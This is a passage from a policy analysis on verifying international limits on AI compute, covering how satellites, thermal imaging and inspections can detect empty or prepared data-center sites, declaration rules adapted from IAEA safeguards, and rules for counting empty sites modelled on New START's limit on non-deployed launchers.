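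Koopmanschap and Barten give a physical reason to expect a limit near 10 MW, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW facility fits in about 2,000 square metres, and only 3 percent of US commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a building that small with a cooling tower stands out. At 1 MW, a data center can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket. At 0.1 MW, it fits in a 12-metre container and has nothing distinctive on the outside.

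They conclude that detection becomes much harder below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, but acknowledge that this number rests on Clymer's analysis alone and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They do not rule out that a government could deliberately hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

### Whether the results apply to sites without chips

No published study has tested a classifier on empty data centers, so we have to reason from the visible features of each kind of site.

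A fitted-out hall's cooling towers, generators and substation look the same from above whether or not there are servers inside. A classifier using ordinary daylight images should therefore find fitted-out halls about as well as working ones. Epoch AI's cooling method should work too, since it measures what the cooling plant could support. The only difference is that converting megawatts to chips now gives the number of chips the owner might install.

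The 10 MW result probably does not hold for a powered shell, which may have no cooling plant or generators and look like a large plain building beside a substation. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellites may struggle to tell data centers from other industrial buildings and suggests cooling as a key difference. A classifier could easily mistake a 100 MW shell without cooling equipment for a warehouse. Estimating the shell's capacity from its cooling equipment would also give zero, or far too low a figure if crews had installed only some of the towers.

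The substation is the best remaining clue. It is large, it usually stands outdoors in the United States, and its transformer takes a long time to obtain. Its size gives a rough idea of the available power. At the first Colossus site in Memphis, the local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for one planned substation. The Federation of American Scientists inferred that another of about the same size would also supply about 150 MW, which matched the utility's statement. This is only one case, and the analyst could compare the substation with a nearby one whose capacity was published, so it does not establish a general error rate.

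Substations are also an ambiguous clue. One beside a data center may serve a different customer, and in China and the Gulf states they are often inside a building. A site of around 10 MW may also be able to connect to existing local lines without a large substation of its own, so substations probably become less useful as a clue at about the same size as cooling towers do.

Land banks are almost invisible in satellite images. The only practical way to find them from outside is to check permits, land records and grid contracts, and to apply the tests for speculative requests.

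After finding a site, analysts need to know whether it has started running. Satellites record different colours at slightly different moments, so a spinning fan can leave a coloured smear in an image. Epoch AI looks for these smears at Huawei's campus in Horinger, as well as for water vapour above the cooling towers and cars parked outside. In March 2026 it judged that Building 4 was not fully operating, because there was no vapour above the building and a crane was still over the roof, but by May the fans were moving.

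Building 2 on the same campus is an example of a site between completion and operation. It was structurally complete in June 2026 and had little construction activity by 18 August. A local government announcement dated its completion filing to around 23 September. Epoch AI allows three months after that to install servers and expects the building to be running by 22 December. For much of the autumn it was probably a prepared site of about 46 MW, but no exterior image could show whether racks had started to arrive.

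Thermal images may give a clearer sign that a site is running. Scher and Thiergart expect a working data center to stay within a narrow temperature range all day, because its chips run constantly. The British company SatVu says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that its images, with 3.5-metre resolution, can reveal the start of operation days or weeks before a public announcement. Its HotSat-2 satellite entered commercial service in June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). SatVu is selling the images and gives no error rate. A cold building could be full of chips that nobody has switched on, so thermal images can show that a site is in use but not that it is empty.

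### Inspecting an empty shell

Inspectors would start with a site's building plans. In nuclear safeguards, a government gives the International Atomic Energy Agency the design of each facility, and inspectors compare the building with that design during construction and afterwards. This check, called design information verification, lets them notice a room or a pipe that has no declared purpose. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* includes a similar check for data centers.

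For a powered shell, the owner would supply floor plans, a diagram of the electrical system and the cooling design. Inspectors would look for undeclared halls, a second power feed, or space for more transformers than the plans show. They could also compare the declared plans with satellite images taken before the roof goes on, which the Federation of American Scientists notes may show how the builder intends to lay out the racks.

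Inspectors then have to confirm that the site contains no AI chips. This is simple in a bare hall but slower in one with racks, crates and storerooms. How thoroughly they must search depends on the agreement. The draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues limits undeclared hardware to 16 H100-equivalents, or two ordinary eight-chip servers. Inspectors would have to open every cabinet and crate to rule out so few chips. An electricity meter could not replace this search, because 16 chips would add only about 16 kilowatts to the building's load and stored chips would add nothing.

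Inspectors would then measure how much computing the site could support. They can read the ratings of the transformers, switchgear and chillers, and compare them with the grid contract. The lowest of these sets the limit. A shell with 130 MW of power and no cooling could not run chips today, but it could support about 100 MW of IT power once crews install a cooling plant. In a fitted-out hall, engineers can connect large electric heaters in place of servers to test whether the power and cooling systems can carry the full load. Builders often run this test themselves, so inspectors could attend it.

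Inspectors should also visit the owner's warehouses, because they cannot tell from the building alone whether its switchgear and cooling equipment are already in storage. A powered shell with that equipment in storage is many months closer to running chips than one with nothing on order.

Before leaving, inspectors could put seals on the loading doors and on the main breakers that feed the halls. With an ordinary seal, inspectors learn that someone has opened it only when they return. An electronic seal can record when it is opened and send an alert. Cameras at the loading doors would show what comes in. At the rack size and chip performance assumed earlier, a full 100 MW site needs about 560 racks, and their delivery would be hard to miss on working cameras. But six racks could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in 27 days, so under a low compute limit the cameras would have to record the first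 few deliveries.

Seven of the eight proposed agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include on-site inspectors, six include short-notice inspections of suspected sites, and five include tamper-proof cameras. These measures are meant to find chips or monitor their use. An empty hall is easier to monitor than chips in use, because a camera only has to show whether equipment has arrived.

Inspecting an empty shell should also be easier for a government to accept. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that every added measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. An empty shell contains no models, training data or code, though inspectors would still learn the site's layout, suppliers and capacity. The objection becomes much stronger once chips arrive, so the parties would need to agree beforehand whether the cameras stay.

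An alert would not prove a violation. The owner may be installing ordinary cloud servers, or a maintenance crew may have broken a seal by mistake. Inspectors would have to return and look at the equipment, and a slow visit would use up much of the warning time.

People could also provide warning. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as separate layers of verification, alongside devices attached to chips. Finishing a large hall takes electricians, pipefitters and delivery drivers, many from outside firms, so more people would notice the construction than would know about a secret training run. The paper says it is unclear how effective such programmes are, because that depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are.

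### How much warning each method gives

A method's guaranteed warning time is the time from the visible sign to the first running chips, minus both the longest gap between checks and the time needed to examine the results. The next table assumes one satellite image a month and ten days to analyse it, daily camera images and one day to review them, and a visit every 90 days to check ordinary seals. The warning times in the table are calculated from the build times given earlier, not measured.

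| Sign | Time from sign to running chips | Guaranteed warning |
|---|---|---|
| Permits granted for a new site | 18–30 months | Up to 18–30 months, or none if the government waives permits |
| Order for a substation transformer | 12–24 months or more | About the same if the supplier reports it, none if the transformer is already in storage |
| Land clearing in satellite images | 13 months, as at Abilene | Nearly 12 months |
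| Finished roof in satellite images, equipment in storage | 150 days | 110 days |
| Fit-out starting in a shell with cameras | 150 days | 148 days |
| Broken ordinary seal on a shell | 150 days | 60 days |
| Racks arriving in a fitted-out hall with cameras | 1–3 months | 1–3 months, less two days |
| Broken ordinary seal on a fitted-out hall | 1–3 months | None |
| Heat, moving fans or a high electrical load | Chips are already running | None |

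Public researchers usually get images less than once a month. Epoch AI's published timeline for Horinger has no entry between 11 June 2025 and 5 March 2026, a gap of almost nine months. A party with the equipment in storage could finish a powered shell and start training in that time. Governments can buy images more often, but clouds sometimes block the view.

Signs that appear only when chips are running can still be useful if the limit is high. A full 100 MW site needs about 289 days to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, so a thermal image in the first month would leave more than eight months to respond. The same site needs only seven hours for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Under a low limit, fitted-out halls need cameras or electronic seals, because neither satellites nor quarterly visits would give dependable warning.

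None of the on-site methods helps with a building that nobody has identified as a prepared site. At xAI's first Memphis cluster, the generators arrived only two to three months before the first use of power. On the same assumptions, monthly images of the factory would have given roughly one to two months' warning if an analyst already had a reason to watch it.

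## Writing a rule that prepared sites be declared

A duty to declare prepared sites would give inspectors a list to start from, including land banks and plain-looking shells that an outside search may miss. Inspectors could visit each shell before fit-out begins and record what is there, so they could spot later changes.

Such a record can be useful even if it is false. In 1992 North Korea told the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that it had separated less than 100 grams of plutonium, all in one campaign, but samples pointed to several. The IAEA then demanded a special inspection of two suspected waste sites, according to *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol*, a history of reforms to nuclear inspection.

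A duty to declare would also give parties grounds to challenge a site they discover themselves. At least one government suspected Iraq's enrichment plant at Tarmiya before the 1991 Gulf War, but according to the same history, it is unclear whether the IAEA could have followed up such a tip without much stronger evidence. Under an agreement that limits only chips, a party that finds a rival's undeclared 200 MW shell has no grounds for complaint, because the shell is lawful. If the agreement required shells to be declared, failing to declare one would be a violation even before any chips arrived.

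However, declaring sites does not limit them. A party could declare 10 GW of empty shells, comply fully, and still have all of them on the day it left the agreement. Exposing a false declaration may not help either. North Korea refused the special inspection, and the UN Security Council could not compel it to comply. Declaration gives the other parties time to respond, but this helps little unless they have agreed on a response.

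### How nuclear safeguards moved their deadline

Nuclear safeguards are the best precedent for when a site must be declared, because a half-built enrichment plant without uranium is much like a data center without chips. Under a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state accepts IAEA checks on all its nuclear material. The agreement's Subsidiary Arrangements set the practical details, and Code 3.1 of those arrangements covers the reporting of facility designs. Until 1992, the standard text required states to submit a new facility's design at least 180 days before nuclear material entered it.

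The weakness of that deadline became clear after the Gulf War, when inspectors in Iraq found large undeclared plants, including Ash Sharqat and Al Furat. Construction was well advanced, but the plants still held no nuclear material, and Iraq was not yet firmly obliged to report them.

In February 1992 the IAEA's Board of Governors approved an earlier deadline. Guidance from the IAEA sets out the steps in the modified Code 3.1. A state provides:

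- preliminary design information as soon as it decides to build or authorises construction, whichever is earlier;
- more detail as the design develops;
- a completed questionnaire at least 180 days before construction starts;
- a questionnaire on the facility as built, at least 180 days before nuclear material arrives.

The IAEA's staff wanted to make it harder for a state to get a plant ready to operate unnoticed, to remove doubt about whether the state meant to accept inspections there, and to gain time to plan them. Germany and others objected that it would be hard to tell so early what information was relevant. India and Zaire called early design information too trivial and too expensive to collect. Brazil, speaking also for Argentina, proposed collecting it in stages, and the final version did so. The first notice can be as short as "two light water reactors, approximately 700 MW each."

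Iran followed the old timing rule until February 2003. That month it first declared two enrichment plants at Natanz, six months after the media had reported on the site. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), the pilot plant was nearly complete. A much larger plant, for over 50,000 centrifuges, was under construction and would not start receiving them until early 2005. Under the old rule, Iran could have waited at least another year to declare the larger plant.

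Iran accepted the modified code that month, but in March 2007 it announced that it would return to the old timing. The IAEA's *Statement by the Legal Adviser* (2009) concluded that Iran could not make this change unilaterally and was acting inconsistently with its Subsidiary Arrangements. But the adviser found it difficult to call the late reporting a breach of the safeguards agreement itself, which requires design information only "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced". For about 22 years, the IAEA had accepted that the old timing met that requirement. A compute agreement should therefore put its notice periods in the treaty text.

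Iran also refused to let inspectors visit its unfinished reactor at Arak, arguing that a visit was premature under the old reporting deadline. The adviser rejected this, because the right to verify a design applies at every stage of construction. A compute agreement should likewise keep the right to visit separate from the reporting deadlines.

### Which stage should trigger a declaration

The old nuclear deadline depended on an event that the state scheduled. A rule requiring notice 180 days before chips arrive would have the same flaw. The owner of a finished shell could truthfully say it had no plans to install chips, and it would owe no declaration until it changed its mind. The modified code avoids this by starting from the decision to build, but a private company's decision is hard to date. Permits and signed contracts are dated, so they make better triggers.

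Land banks need lighter treatment, and the Additional Protocol offers a model. This agreement, approved in 1997, supplements a state's safeguards agreement and gives the IAEA more information and access. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to have Safeguards Agreements and Additional Protocols with the IAEA* counts 137 states with both agreements in force at the end of 2024. Under Article 2.a.(x) of the protocol, a state declares its general plans for nuclear development over the next ten years, once the responsible authorities have approved them. It updates the plans every year.

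The IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004) illustrates this with an invented country, Ruritania. Ruritania first lists a power station with three reactors somewhere in the west of the country. In its next declaration, it names the site and cuts the plan to two reactors. Declaring plans does not replace the stricter duty to provide early design information, and a project leaves the list once that duty applies. A compute agreement could treat land banks the same way, but it could not copy the condition that plans be officially approved, because companies need no approval to buy options on land.

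The following schedule adapts both nuclear rules to data centers. The deadlines are judgements based on the build times given earlier.

| Event | What the party declares | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Land bought or optioned | Number of plots and planned megawatts, by region | Yearly |
| Permit granted | Owner, municipality, planned buildings and megawatts | 30 days after the permit |
| Grid contract signed or on-site generators ordered | Exact location, megawatts, start date, equipment on order | 30 days after the contract or order |
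| Power reaches a finished building | Drawings as built, available power, equipment in storage | 30 days after the event |
| Fit-out | Cooling and rack capacity, start date | 180 days before work begins |
| Chip delivery | Type and number of chips, supplier | 90 days before the first delivery |

Each event should trigger a declaration even if an earlier one never happened. Under this rule, the factory that xAI converted in Memphis would have had to be declared once the company ordered generators, whether or not it had a data-center permit. Draft nuclear regulations from the UK government (2026) similarly require an operator to report a change in a facility's purpose as soon as it decides to make one.

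Sites that exist when the agreement takes effect need their own declaration deadline. Under the model nuclear rules, a state has 60 days to submit questionnaires on existing facilities, including any under construction. The same rule for prepared sites would prevent a party from leaving out a half-built campus on the grounds that its permit came before the treaty.

The choice of trigger also determines how many ghost projects reach the inspectors. In Texas, a duty to declare every grid request would send them the whole queue of about 446 GW. If the duty covered only projects under contract, one utility, AEP Texas, would account for 41 GW. That is fewer than 60 sites if they average about 725 MW, as did the projects that the grid operator screened in July. Other utilities would add more sites, but inspectors could work through a list of that length.

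Inspectors would not have to visit every site. The Additional Protocol bars the IAEA from "mechanistically or systematically" verifying states' expanded declarations, so the agency selects locations to visit or follows up on inconsistencies. Inspectors of prepared sites could start with those closest to being able to run chips. A party might still declare dozens of decoys to waste their time, but decoys with signed power contracts would be expensive, and inspectors could ask for purchase orders before travelling. Paperwork can still pile up, so the IAEA encourages states to send their yearly updates early to avoid "a sudden flood of data on 15 May".

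### The size threshold

A site is small enough to ignore if it could not finish a forbidden run before other parties noticed and responded. With 16-bit arithmetic at 40 percent of full speed, each megawatt of IT power delivers 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, so:

threshold in MW = compute limit in FLOP ÷ (4 × 10¹⁷ × response time in seconds)

| Response time | Limit of 10²⁴ FLOP | Limit of 10²⁵ FLOP | Limit of 10²⁷ FLOP |
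|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 0.3 MW | 3 MW | 320 MW |
| One year | 0.08 MW | 0.8 MW | 79 MW |

Under a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, a threshold of 10 MW leaves a wide margin for better chips and for several sites working together. It is also about the size at which satellite searches start to miss data centers, so outsiders would have some chance of finding an undeclared site. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold would have to fall below the size of many ordinary server rooms, because even a 0.5 MW room could finish a run of that size in 58 days. Declaring sites would add little at that limit, and the agreement would have to rely on tracking chips.

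Any threshold gives developers a reason to build just below it. The Additional Protocol addresses this problem for uranium that is not yet pure enough for fuel. A state reports each location that holds more than ten tonnes. For smaller locations that hold more than one tonne, it reports the combined amount if that exceeds ten tonnes. A compute agreement could use the same numbers in megawatts, with individual entries for sites above 10 MW and a national total for those between 1 and 10 MW.

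The protocol's definition of a site would help with divided campuses. It includes neighbouring buildings that provide essential services to a facility, and the IAEA advises that ownership makes no difference. Three 40 MW buildings that share a substation would then count as one 120 MW site, even if three companies owned them.

The threshold should apply to the total power a site could draw from its grid contracts and on-site generation. If it applied to the power in use, every empty shell would be exempt.

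### Who reports

Owners know what is in their buildings and warehouses, and utilities know how much power they have promised and starting when. But a treaty binds states, so the state has to be responsible for the declaration and needs a domestic law that requires companies to report this information. In nuclear safeguards, a national authority collects operators' reports and checks that they are correct and complete before sending them to the IAEA.

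Domestic deadlines should allow time for that check. The draft UK regulations require detailed plans for a converted facility 200 days before work starts. If the deadline for telling the IAEA is 180 days, the national regulator has 20 days to review the plans.

It is better to have both utilities and site owners report, because the national authority can compare their reports. If a utility lists a 150 MW connection where no owner has declared a site, the authority knows to check that location. The comparison is weaker where the state owns both the utility and the developer, as it often does in China. In those cases, foreign suppliers could provide an independent check. Under the Additional Protocol, states report exports of specified nuclear equipment every quarter, and the IAEA can ask the importing state to confirm that a shipment arrived. A similar rule for large transformers, switchgear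 and AI servers would help reveal stockpiles of imported equipment, but not of equipment that a party makes for itself.

The Additional Protocol requires states only to make "every reasonable effort" to provide information about some research done without government involvement. Companies own most American data centers, so the same phrase in a compute agreement would weaken the duty to declare most American sites.

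### Trade secrets and lists of targets

Developers have good reasons to keep some of this information private. A landowner who learns that a cloud company holds options on the neighbouring fields will raise the price, and delivery dates for chips can reveal a company's plans to its competitors. The schedule above protects land options by reporting them only as regional totals. Declarations can omit prices, but the name of the future user is harder to omit because inspectors need it to recognise duplicate projects.

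Nuclear agreements protect commercially sensitive information by restricting who receives it. Iran's safeguards agreement obliges the IAEA to "take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets" and restricts what it may share with other states. A compute agreement could include the same obligation, though a promise of confidentiality cannot rule out leaks or spying.

Governments may worry more about handing an enemy a list of targets. In 1991, the year allied aircraft bombed Iraqi reactors, an IAEA conference committee had on its agenda a ban on attacking peaceful nuclear installations, "whether under construction or in operation". A declaration reveals much more about a plain building with an indoor substation than about a large campus that satellites already show. An attacker could delay such a building by a year or more by destroying its transformers.

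To reduce this risk, the inspectorate could keep exact locations to itself and tell a party only whether a building at given coordinates was on the list. A party that found a suspicious building could then challenge it if it was undeclared, without seeing where the declared sites were. The inspectorate would have to limit the number of questions, or a party could reconstruct the list by asking about every large building in the country.

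### Updates and notice before work starts

Yearly updates are too slow for prepared sites. Under the Additional Protocol, a state's update for each calendar year is due by 15 May of the following year, so a change made in January may go unreported for 16 months. An owner with the equipment in storage can turn a powered shell into a running cluster in five or six months. The yearly declaration is still useful for confirming the whole list, but changes of stage and movements of stored equipment need reporting within 30 days.

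Requiring notice before fit-out should cost most developers little. Switchgear usually takes more than 180 days to arrive, so developers can name a starting date that far ahead. Chip deliveries are harder to predict, because companies commit to servers only a few months in advance. Keeping a finished 100 MW site waiting for a full 90-day notice period would cost the owner about $136 million at the rate Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimated. Owners could avoid most of that cost by giving notice when they order the chips and correcting the date later.

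Some will ask for exceptions to the notice period. US nuclear operators must report certain modifications 180 days ahead, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can approve a shorter period in an emergency. In a compute agreement, an exception that a party's own regulator can grant would be dangerous, because a government planning a breakout could declare an emergency. The inspectorate should have to consent to any shorter period and visit the site before the chips are installed.

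The duty to give notice helps even against a party that intends to cheat and will not comply, because it makes unannounced work a violation in itself. Without it, crews could spend five months fitting out a hall while their government described the work as routine.

### What existing reports could supply

The European Union already has a reporting system that covers much smaller sites. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) requires operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed IT power demand to report every year to a European database. The trade association EUDCA lists 31 data points for these reports, including the site's name, location, energy use and computing equipment.

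The regulation appears to leave out empty sites. It defines installed demand as the combined power rating of the servers, storage and network equipment in the computer rooms, which is zero in an empty hall. A new data center also reports only for the period it has operated. A half-empty campus would report mainly what it had installed, not what its grid contract would let it add.

The regulation also defines a "rated" load, the most that a site's power distribution and cooling can support. This measure would cover fitted-out halls but not a powered shell, which has no cooling yet. To cover shells, the EU would have to add contracted power and its start date, and remove the condition that the site be in operation.

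Other gaps matter more for a treaty than for energy policy. The reports give a site's location only as a municipality code. The Commission and member states must keep data on individual sites confidential, so they would need new legal authority to share it with an international inspectorate. Denmark's version of the rule, in the legal database Retsinformation, exempts data centers used solely for defence and civil protection. A compute agreement with that exemption would let a party hide its most worrying sites by transferring them to its military. A draft label from the European Commission (2026) would show each data center's name, operator and location, but it relies on the same reports and would not cover empty buildings.

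The Texas audit is a better model for the contents of a declaration because it covers unbuilt projects, but a treaty would have to add a question about chips.

### A sample declaration

The invented site below has three buildings, each designed to draw 100 MW including cooling.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Date of declaration | 15 January 2028 |
| Site | Northmoor campus, with coordinates and a map of every building |
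| Owner and end user | Northmoor Land, a subsidiary of a named cloud company; no end user yet |
| Building 1 | Powered shell; 100 MW from the grid since 20 December 2027; halls empty |
| Building 2 | Power contracted; 100 MW from the grid from 1 March 2029; foundations only; no transformer ordered |
| Building 3 | Permitted; no power contract, no generators ordered |
| Equipment in storage | Switchgear and chillers for Building 1, at the owner's warehouse 12 km away |
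| AI chips | None on site and none on order |
| Next fit-out | Building 1, starting 1 August 2028 |
| First chip delivery | Not before January 2029; separate notice to follow |
| Evidence attached | Deed, permits, grid contract, drawings as built, purchase orders |
| Checked by | Utility (power and dates); national authority (all entries) |

With an allowance for cooling, each building could hold about 77,000 H100-equivalents, or 231,000 for the campus. An energy report would show almost no electricity use at the campus, and a grid queue would show 200 MW but not whether a building was an empty shell or only foundations.

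The stored equipment is the most important entry because it puts Building 1 five to six months from running chips instead of 12 to 15. Inspectors should therefore visit that building and the warehouse first. Building 2 needs 13 to 27 months because nobody has ordered its transformer, and Building 3 needs 18 to 30. If cameras showed crews installing chillers in Building 1 in April 2028, the owner would have broken its declared schedule, and the other parties could demand an explanation and a visit about five months before the first chips could run.

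## Counting prepared sites toward a party's compute

An agreement that limits each party's total computing capacity has to specify how much an empty prepared site adds to that total, because a declaration only describes the site. The Northmoor campus could count as anything from zero to 231,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the counting rule.

Four rules are plausible:

- a site counts as zero until chips arrive;
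- a site counts at its full planned power;
- a site counts at a share of its planned power, which rises with its readiness stage;
- a party's sites count only for the chips that it could install in them within a stated time.

The thresholds Koopmanschap and Barten list do not apply to a site without chips, so existing proposals in effect count such a site as zero compute. Nuclear arms control has a precedent for the opposite choice.

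### New START's limit on empty launchers

New START was a treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, in force from February 2011. From February 2018 it limited each side to:

- 1,550 warheads on deployed missiles and bombers;
- 700 deployed missiles and bombers;
- 800 missile launchers and bombers, whether deployed or not.

A launcher is the container that a missile is fired from, such as an underground silo or a tube in a submarine. It was classed as deployed while it held a missile. If crews took the missile out, even for maintenance, the launcher became non-deployed and the owner had five days to notify the other side. The empty launcher still counted as one toward the limit of 800.

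When the two presidents outlined the treaty in 2009, they planned to limit only warheads and delivery systems. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*, the negotiators added the third limit to restrict each side's ability to "break out" by filling empty launchers. A party at both limits had 100 launchers or bombers in reserve, so using them all would have raised its deployed force by a seventh. In March 2023 the United States declared 662 deployed and 800 in total, so it could not have added another empty silo without removing a launcher or bomber.

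New START did not limit spare missiles. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that each side had to keep them at specified places away from the launchers and mark them with unique identifiers. The parties also banned systems for rapid reloading. Spare missiles mattered less because there were few empty launchers to put them in. A compute agreement that limits chips but not buildings takes the reverse approach, which can also work because a party needs both chips and buildings. But it depends entirely on an accurate chip count, since the agreement would not restrict the space available for hidden chips.

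Inspectors checked empty launchers by looking inside. Each side could make 18 short-notice inspections a year, ten of them at bases for deployed weapons. On each visit to a missile or submarine base, the team could choose one launcher that the host had declared empty. Within an hour after the team named the base, the host had to stop moving missiles and stop opening silo doors. At a silo, the inspectors checked the coordinates with a satellite receiver, and the host opened the door. If there was a missile inside, the inspectors could count its warheads.

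Ten launchers a year was a small sample of the 138 non-deployed launchers and bombers that the United States declared in 2023. The check worked as a deterrent because the host did not know which launcher the team would choose. Sampling powered shells in the same way would be practical, but each visit would take longer because inspectors would be looking for something much smaller than a missile, which fills a silo. The most compute that Scher and colleagues would allow outside monitored facilities is 16 H100-equivalents, which fit in two servers.

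The treaty's drafters also had to decide when a new launcher began to count. A silo counted once crews had installed its door and closed it for the first time, even if it had never held a missile. That event is visible by satellite, and the owner cannot easily dispute it. The nearest equivalent for a data center is the day power reaches a finished building.

New START's count was a poor guide to how quickly each side could expand, because it gave little weight to bombers, the fastest way to add warheads. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* estimates that the United States would need several years to reload 50 empty silos, each of which had counted in full toward the treaty's limit of 800 launchers and bombers. It could load up to 800 weapons onto its bombers within days or weeks. Each deployed bomber can carry 16 to 20 warheads but counted as only one. Neither side routinely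 keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so counting those on board would have given zero. The negotiators agreed on one instead, reasoning that bombers are too slow for a first strike.

Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. In September 2025 it offered to observe the main limits for a year after the treaty ended, but the United States never formally replied, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. The next day Thomas DiNanno, a senior US official, told a disarmament conference that the United States "retains non-deployed nuclear capacity" which the president could decide to use (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*, 2026). The limit had kept that reserve small, but the reserve outlasted the treaty, as powered shells would outlast a compute agreement. Nothing has replaced the limits. China, Russia and the United States announced a dialogue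 on nuclear risks in November, but their joint statement contained no steps toward new limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

### Where a powered building differs from a launcher

Unlike a missile silo, which has one use, a powered building can house ordinary cloud servers, data storage, cryptocurrency mining or AI chips that serve existing models. Counting every shell as training capacity would therefore include part of a party's civilian economy. MIRI's *Summary* of its research on verification recommends tracking chips rather than data centers, partly because many data centers do not train AI. The underlying paper, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, advises monitoring both chips and data centers, but adds that chips are closer to the activity an agreement would regulate and that several data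 centers may be able to train one model together.

New START had a procedure for equipment with two uses. A bomber converted to conventional weapons stopped counting toward the treaty's limits if inspections or satellite images could distinguish it from a nuclear bomber. The United States also converted four launch tubes on each of its ballistic missile submarines so they could not fire missiles. These conversions were reversible. In July 2025 Congress set aside $62 million to reopen the tubes after the treaty ended. The Federation of American Scientists expects the work to take several months, if not years.

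A compute agreement could borrow this procedure for fitted-out halls. A hall with air cooling and low-power racks, suitable for storage, could count for less because its owner would need 5 to 15 months to refit it for modern AI servers. The procedure would not work for powered shells, because an empty building meant for cloud storage may look the same inside as one meant for AI training, and the owner can choose between the two uses later.

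Chips depend less on purpose-built shells than missiles do on launchers. The limit on launchers was effective because a missile is of little use without one. A party with chips and no shell can put them in a factory, as xAI did in Memphis, or in a tent, as Meta did. A count of declared shells would miss such sites, so a low count would be weaker reassurance than a low number of launchers.

Finally, a launcher holds one missile, but the computing capacity of a megawatt depends on the chips it powers. A megawatt provides less than half as much capacity with Huawei's chips at Horinger as with H100s, so any rule that converts megawatts into computing capacity has to specify which chips to assume.

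### Four formulas

In each formula below, the count is the number of H100-equivalents that prepared sites add to a party's total, *p* is the IT power of one site in megawatts, and each megawatt powers 1,000 H100-equivalents.

Under the zero rule, the formula is simply:

count = 0

The party's total is then the number of chips it has, which the agreement has to establish anyway. This makes the rule easy to apply and leaves little room for dispute over buildings. The obvious way to game it is to delay when chips count as having arrived. If chips count only after installation, a party can store them next to a fitted-out hall and report nothing until one to three months before the cluster runs. New START avoided this problem by covering each new missile from when it left the factory, and a compute agreement could do the same for chips. Even then, the party could leave chips abroad with a friendly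 supplier, and it could build any number of halls without changing its count.

A count at full planned power includes those halls:

count = 1,000 × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + …)

This method needs one figure for each site, which inspectors can check against the grid contract, the transformer rating and any on-site generators. Northmoor would count as the full 231,000 H100-equivalents, even though one of its three buildings has only a permit.

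A party that wants a low count could sign a contract for 50 MW with an option on another 200 MW, or declare a building as a warehouse. A party might instead want a high count if its required cuts are measured from that count. Suppose an agreement required each party to cut its total to 20 percent below its level on a starting date. A party with 10 GW of working data centers could take cheap options on land for another 10 GW shortly before that date. It would then have to cut 4 GW, and could do so just by letting some of the options lapse. Counting sites only once power reaches a finished building would prevent this, but would leave out every site at an earlier stage.

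Weighting the power by readiness stage is a compromise:

count = 1,000 × (*w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + *w*₃*p*₃ + …)

The weight *w* is between zero and one. Negotiators could simply pick the weights, as they did for bombers, but it is better to derive them from time. Over a period of 24 months, a site that needs six months to finish could run for the other 18, or three-quarters of the period. Its weight would be 0.75. In general:

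*w* = 1 − (months left ÷ 24), or zero if the site needs more than 24 months

The next table applies this to typical times for US sites, taken from the ranges given earlier.

| Readiness stage | Months left | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted out without chips | 2 | 0.92 |
| Powered shell, equipment in storage | 6 | 0.75 |
| Powered shell, nothing on order | 14 | 0.42 |
| Power contracted | 18 | 0.25 |
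| Permitted | 24 | 0 |
| Land held | 24–54 | 0 |

Northmoor would count as about 77,000 H100-equivalents. About 58,000 of these come from the powered shell, 19,000 from the building with contracted power, and none from the building with only a permit.

To apply this rule, inspectors need to know the stage of every site and the location of its switchgear and cooling equipment. An owner can game the rule by stopping just before the next stage. A site with 100 MW of IT power goes from 25,000 H100-equivalents to 75,000 when it becomes a powered shell with its equipment in storage. The owner could leave part of the roof unfinished, or keep the switchgear in another company's name to bring the weight down to 0.42. Negotiators would also argue over the weights, since each party would want low ones for the stages where it has the most sites. Using the months left at each site instead of a fixed weight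 per stage would remove the jumps between stages, but the parties could then dispute every estimate.

None of these three rules asks whether the party has chips for its sites. Installable capacity does, by taking the smaller of what the sites can hold and what the chips can fill by month *t*:

count(*t*) = min [ 1,000 × (total *p* of sites ready by month *t*), *S* + *D* × *t* ]

Here *S* is the party's stock of uninstalled chips and *D* is the number it receives each month, both in H100-equivalents. The formula gives one figure for the whole country. It cannot give one for a single site like Northmoor, because the same chips could go to any of the party's sites.

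Stored chips must not count twice, once in the party's chip inventory and again in its installable capacity. The simplest total is the chips already running plus the installable capacity.

The formula needs more data than the other rules. Inspectors would have to know when each site could be ready, how many chips the party has in storage, how many its factories make, and how many it imports. Governments guard some of these figures closely. A party could hide chips, or ask another country to hold them until it needs them. It could also keep a large site just outside the time window, since a shell that needs seven months counts as zero if *t* is six months.

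The window *t* should follow from the terms of the agreement. One sensible value is the withdrawal notice period, because a party could prepare openly during that time. Scher and colleagues propose twelve months' notice, while New START required three months. A second, longer window would cover sites that a party had deliberately left unfinished.

### A worked example with two countries

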